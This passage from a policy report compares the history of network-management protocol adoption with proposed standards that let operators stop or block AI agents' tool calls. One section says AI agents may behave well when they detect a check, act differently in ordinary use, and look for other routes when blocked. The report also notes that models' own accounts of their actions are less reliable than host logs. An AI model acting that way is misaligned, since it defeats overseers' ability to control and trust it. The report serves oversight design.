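A bank could avoid this problem by specifying results. It might require each supplier to block new tool calls within five seconds of a stop order, report which actions had already gone through, and provide a second way to send the order if the first failed. These terms would be useful and probably stricter than anything in Article 14. But each supplier could meet them through its own private interface, so the bank would still have to write separate software for each one.

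To get a common interface, the bank would have to name a standard, a version and the optional parts it needed, and then test the product. It would have to arrange much of that testing itself, because neither ACS project checks whether a supplier's host enforces the verdicts.

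## How far network devices and AI agents can be compared

A bank that names a control standard in its contracts is betting that the standard will still be in use years later. In 2008, Thaler and Aboba tried to explain why some protocols last. Their explanation fits much of the history of network management, but the same factors could affect standards for AI agents differently because agents differ from routers.

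### Initial success and wild success

Thaler and Aboba list seven factors that help a protocol succeed at first:

1. It meets a real need, so its benefits exceed its costs.
2. Early adopters gain from it before everyone else joins.
3. Free code is available.
4. People can use it without legal or financial obstacles.
5. Anyone can get the specification.
6. Everyone it affects can take part in maintaining it.
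7. Its technical design is good.

Adopting a new network protocol can require new hardware, retraining and changes to how a company makes money. For example, multicast saves bandwidth by sending one stream of data to many receivers. It never caught on between networks because many Internet providers charged for bandwidth and every router along the path had to support multicast.

When rival protocols offer similar benefits, the more open one often succeeds. RADIUS and TACACS+ both check who may log in to a network. TACACS+ had the better design in most respects, but RADIUS offered free code and an open specification earlier, and Thaler and Aboba think this is why it won. The Wireless Application Protocol, an early way of bringing web content to phones, did badly on nearly every success factor. It had no open code, two patents that required royalties and a $27,000 fee for anyone who wanted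 a say in it.

Three more factors have little effect at first but matter later: room for extensions, no built-in limit on scale, and adequate security. They help a protocol become "wildly successful", meaning that people use it on a far larger scale than its designers intended, or for other purposes. For example, HTTP began as a way to fetch web pages, and programmers now use it to connect many kinds of software.

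A popular protocol also attracts attackers, and people use it in ways its designers never tested. Thaler and Aboba warn of "death by success". SNMP survived, but the flaws disclosed in 2002 were so serious partly because a protocol designed in a hurry for Internet gateways had spread to many other kinds of products.

### The factors applied to five cases

Thaler and Aboba advise judging new protocols by the initial factors and leaving the other three for later. The table therefore lists only the initial factors, and it combines those on open specifications and unrestricted use. Its last column covers OWASP's standard and Microsoft's specification.

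| Factor | SNMP for monitoring | SNMP for configuration | CMIP | NETCONF | AI agent control in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real need | Strong: operators had few tools for a fast-growing Internet | Weak: typed commands already did the job | Weak on the Internet, stronger for telephone carriers that needed confirmed alarms | Strong: operators had asked for most of its features | Mixed: buyers gain a lot, but AI agents' makers gain little |
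| Early benefit | Strong: each monitored device is useful alone | Weak: operators still needed typed commands for missing settings | Weak: it needed other OSI layers or a substitute | Medium: it makes changes safer even on one vendor's devices | Medium: adapters work with hooks that already exist |
| Free code | Strong: two universities gave versions away | Strong: the same code | Weak: no public version for TCP/IP by mid-1989 | Medium: tools exist, but operators want more | Medium: Microsoft has a library, OWASP has less |
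| Open specification, free use | Strong: anyone could download it | Strong: the same documents | Weak: the documents were expensive | Strong: anyone can download it | Strong: both use the MIT licence |
| Open maintenance | Strong: the IETF took charge | Medium: the IETF took years to agree on security | Medium: national bodies voted at ISO | Strong: the IETF maintains it, though slowly | Medium: OWASP is a non-profit, but Microsoft controls its own text |
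| Technical design | Medium: simple, but slow with large tables | Weak: one change can take many messages | Strong: one request can cover many objects | Strong: drafts and timed reversals, both optional | Unproven: neither lets an outside operator send a stop command |
| Result | Very widespread | Rare, except on equipment such as cable modems | Mostly telephone networks | In use, but its success is disputed | Too early to tell |

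The two SNMP columns are the most informative because monitoring and configuration shared the same code and documents. Openness therefore can't explain why operators used SNMP for monitoring but seldom for configuration. The two uses differed in need, early benefit and design, though Thaler and Aboba give design little weight. The 2026 specifications do well on openness but less well on need, so their openness may not be enough to get them adopted.

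NETCONF is the hardest case to judge as a success or failure. At the IAB's 2024 workshop, some participants thought it had succeeded in larger networks, while many operators said they still needed typed commands and scripts. Hardaker and Dhody report that the workshop reached no consensus on this. Participants did agree that NETCONF and YANG don't fully cover many devices.

A company can use a control interface for its own AI agents whether or not anyone else adopts it, just as it could use SNMP on its own network. The table leaves out this advantage. *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (2017) analysed about 250 RFCs and found that protocols face greater challenges when they need the whole Internet to adopt them.

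### What an action means

A network port has a few known states. Disabling a port may be harmless or may cut off a hospital, but "down" means the same thing on every router. When an AI agent issues a $400 refund, the tool call can look the same whether the refund is correct or fraudulent. A checker needs the order, the conversation and the shop's rules to tell which it is.

Researchers tried to standardise the meaning of messages between software agents well before large language models existed. Two languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, labelled each message with its purpose, such as "request", "inform" or "query", and set rules for the conversation that followed. Du and colleagues report that both remained largely research prototypes, and blame the lack of Internet-scale addressing, verifiable identities and governance. This suggests that carefully defined meanings aren't enough to get a standard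 adopted, though it doesn't prove that shared meanings are impossible.

A control interface may not need to define so much. At the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, Artur Hecker warned that the group would never finish unless it separated the protocol from the structure of the context in each use. Hecker thought the group might, at most, attempt to define some descriptive information and pointers to contents that the protocol doesn't interpret. The two 2026 specifications come close to this, since they pass a tool's inputs to the checker and let each tool's maker name those inputs.

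The need for context is a bigger obstacle to common rules than to common commands. Two companies can disagree about which refunds are suspicious and still use the same message to block a refund.

### Who runs the software

A network operator can usually unplug its own router, save its configuration or refuse an update. A company that rents an AI agent as a finished service may not be able to do any of these, because the agent runs on the supplier's servers and the supplier chooses which controls to offer.

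Hosting AI agents on the supplier's own systems could help or hinder a standard. A supplier that wanted to support the standard could turn it on for every customer at once, whereas router makers had to wait for customers to upgrade. But when router makers neglected configuration through SNMP, operators could at least write scripts around the command line. Customers of a hosted AI agent have fewer workarounds if the supplier offers only a web page with a button.

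Cable companies managed modems in other people's homes, so a company doesn't need to hold equipment to manage it. They could refuse to connect a modem that didn't comply. A bank can similarly refuse an AI agent access to its databases and payment systems if the agent doesn't meet its terms. Microsoft's preview of identities for other companies' AI agents, announced in November 2026, works at the point of access and doesn't change the supplier's host. The preview shows that this approach is technically possible, but whether hosting will slow or speed up common control interfaces is still disputed.

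### How an AI agent responds to being checked

A router doesn't pursue goals of its own, though it can have faults and its maker could program it to cheat on a test. An AI agent may behave well when it can tell that someone is checking it and differently in ordinary use. When blocked, it may also look for another way to finish its task. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA treats this as a frequent problem, based on the agencies' expectations rather than a measured rate.

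When a host receives *deny*, ordinary software controls whether the tool call goes out. A tester can check that software for conformance without trusting the model, provided the AI agent can't alter the host or reach the tool by another route. Testing whether the model stops when asked gives much weaker evidence, because the result depends on how the model behaves during the test.

Operators could rely on SNMP to monitor network devices because its error counters were normally accurate. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the host's record of the agent's tool calls. The model's explanation of those calls is less reliable, so a common log format that relied on such explanations would be less useful than SNMP's counters were.

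### Faster updates

Some differences favour standardisation. Thaler and Aboba observe that vendors often add functions only to later software versions, which may require new hardware. An AI agent's host is ordinary software that its supplier can often update in days. MCP went through five versions in 20 months, whereas SNMP took more than 12 years to get from its first full standard to a secure one.

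Fast updates can also break existing programs. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July version as a break with the earlier standard, particularly for large installations. Ghumare explains that version 1.0 of A2A changed the names of task statuses in messages, such as from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A supervisor's program that searched for the old word would have missed every running task until someone corrected it.

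*Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015) found that compatibility with older products is key to the adoption of new versions of a protocol, though not of entirely new protocols. Quick updates may therefore help a control standard get started but later make it harder to keep in use, unless its maintainers keep new versions compatible with old ones.

### Adapters written by AI

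A language model can write adapters that translate between interfaces, which reduces the work of supporting several of them. Participants in the 2024 workshop had already suggested such adapters for network equipment, kept in a shared repository where people could see how much of a device each adapter covered.

The INTA project and Ericsson's 2026 experiment offer some evidence that AI can help with this work, but neither tested adapters that stop or restrict AI agents. Translation mistakes in those adapters are also more serious than a wrong traffic count in a chart, because an agent keeps running if its stop command is mistranslated.

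Cheap adapters reduce a vendor's cost of supporting a standard, but they might also weaken demand for one by making it less expensive for buyers to do without it. An adapter can't supply a function that the vendor left out, so a buyer with excellent adapters might still be unable to pause a particular AI agent.

### A small number of suppliers

A few companies supply most of the leading AI models, and a small group can agree quickly. Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*, reports that a coalition including Google, Microsoft and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub published an open draft specification in June for how AI agents find and verify tools. This is good evidence that competitors can cooperate on connecting AI agents to tools, but not that they would cooperate on outside control of those agents.

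Model suppliers also don't write all the software that would need to support a common control interface. Even if every leading model company adopted one, customers would still need the makers of dozens of frameworks for building hosts to adopt it too.

In the cable industry, the buyers were few and large. Router makers were also fairly concentrated, and engineers came to learn the leading company's command line. A dominant supplier of AI agents could similarly make its private interface the one everyone else has to copy.

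### The case against standardising early

An early standard can lock in the wrong idea. MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol in July 2026, so if another standards body had built a formal standard on them in 2025, it would have had to start revising it almost at once. Cerf's committee similarly found in 1989 that a shared data model had stifled exploration. In Vienna, Grace Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change if the framework it chose turned out to be wrong.

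Grid computing, which links computers at different institutions for large jobs, also standardised early. Two fairly narrow standards, for security certificates and file transfer, were widely used, mainly in science. *The History of the Grid* (2022) describes other specifications as "too ambitious" because they needed agreement from too many people. Several systems, including some in EU-funded projects, adopted specifications for managing work across many computers, but these specifications had yet to make a significant impact. Since all these efforts began early, the breadth of the less successful specifications seems to have hurt them more than their timing did.

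Critics also worry that a common interface gives attackers a common target, as it did with IPMI and home routers. A forged stop command could switch off a bank's fraud detection just as a fraud began. Thaler and Aboba found that security flaws seldom prevent a protocol's initial success, because attackers take little interest until the protocol, and with it the flaw, is widespread. A protocol can survive such flaws if its designers left room for repairs, as SSH's did. Some early online games couldn't stop players from cheating and eventually failed. Private interfaces have flaws too, and fewer outsiders examine them, but one flaw usually exposes only one supplier's customers.

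The remaining danger is that a product can comply with a standard without providing the control the standard is meant to ensure. For example, an MCP server can follow the rules on cancellation but never stop a task. A buyer who sees the standard's name on a product might spend less on other safeguards and end up worse off than with no standard. How often this would happen is unknown. Some participants in the 2024 workshop wanted the IETF to hold back standards until several implementations worked together, which would reduce the danger but take longer.

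### The cost of waiting

Private interfaces become harder to replace the longer people use them. Schoenwaelder's report on the 2002 workshop describes how engineers who had learned a device's commands to set it up naturally used the same commands to automate later changes. Two decades later, the vast majority of smaller operators still managed their networks with command lines and open-source tools, according to the operators' comments that Hardaker and Dhody collected. Participants in the 2024 workshop compared changing management frameworks to the decades-long move from IPv4 to IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's basic protocol.

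Something similar may already be happening with AI agents. Each rule that customers write for one platform's own hooks adds to the work of switching platforms later, although adapters could reduce that work.

People can agree on some things before there is a formal standard. Many of the protocols that Thaler and Aboba studied began outside the IETF, which improved them only once their success was certain. AI already has many candidates, since new groups and specifications seem to appear almost weekly, according to Flanagan. The evidence favours agreeing early on a few functions, such as blocking a tool call and reporting whether a stop succeeded, and leaving a complete framework until people have more experience. Even a small standard could contain a mistake, but fewer products would depend on it and its maintainers could correct it more easily.

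### A handful of related cases

The lessons from network management rest on a few closely related cases. NETCONF was a response to SNMP's failings, cable modems used SNMP, and companies such as Cisco took part in several of the efforts. Studying another network protocol would not reveal whether something peculiar to this industry explains the outcomes.

It is also easy to explain a result once you know it. SNMP's simplicity can be used to explain both its success in monitoring and its failure in configuration. Someone filling in the table above in 1988, without the last row, might have rated CMIP's prospects much higher, as the IAB's committee did. Failed protocols also tend to leave fewer records, so the failures that historians can study may not be typical.

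Thaler and Aboba's work has the same weakness. They acknowledge that they could have chosen many other equally good case studies, and that some failed designs also have success factors. The analysis of 250 RFCs is less vulnerable to this problem because it covers far more protocols, but it leaves out those that never became RFCs. Such a sample would omit MCP, A2A and both ACS specifications.

### Two standards that don't fit

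SSH is evidence that a remote control protocol can spread without powerful buyers or a narrow function. It lets someone log in to a distant computer and run almost any command their account allows, and it spread without a certification programme or large customers demanding it. Thaler and Aboba credit how easy it was to deploy. Competing systems needed a special server or a way of distributing keys in advance, while SSH needed only a program at each end. Some experts criticised it for trusting an unfamiliar computer on first connection, but users liked the convenience.

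SSH standardises the secure connection but leaves the commands to each computer, so settings can still differ between vendors. An equivalent for AI agents would give operators one secure way to reach every supplier's controls, but those controls might still behave differently.

Emergency shutdown systems in industry are more direct evidence that equipment doesn't have to be simple or uniform before an industry can standardise how to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that these systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous, are already widespread and standardised at refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Chemical plants vary far more than cable modems do. However, much of this standardisation concerns how engineers design and test a shutdown system, and operators don't need a single command that works at every plant. If the AI industry followed this example,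 agents could have well-tested stop functions, but a bank with three suppliers could still need a separate stop control for each.
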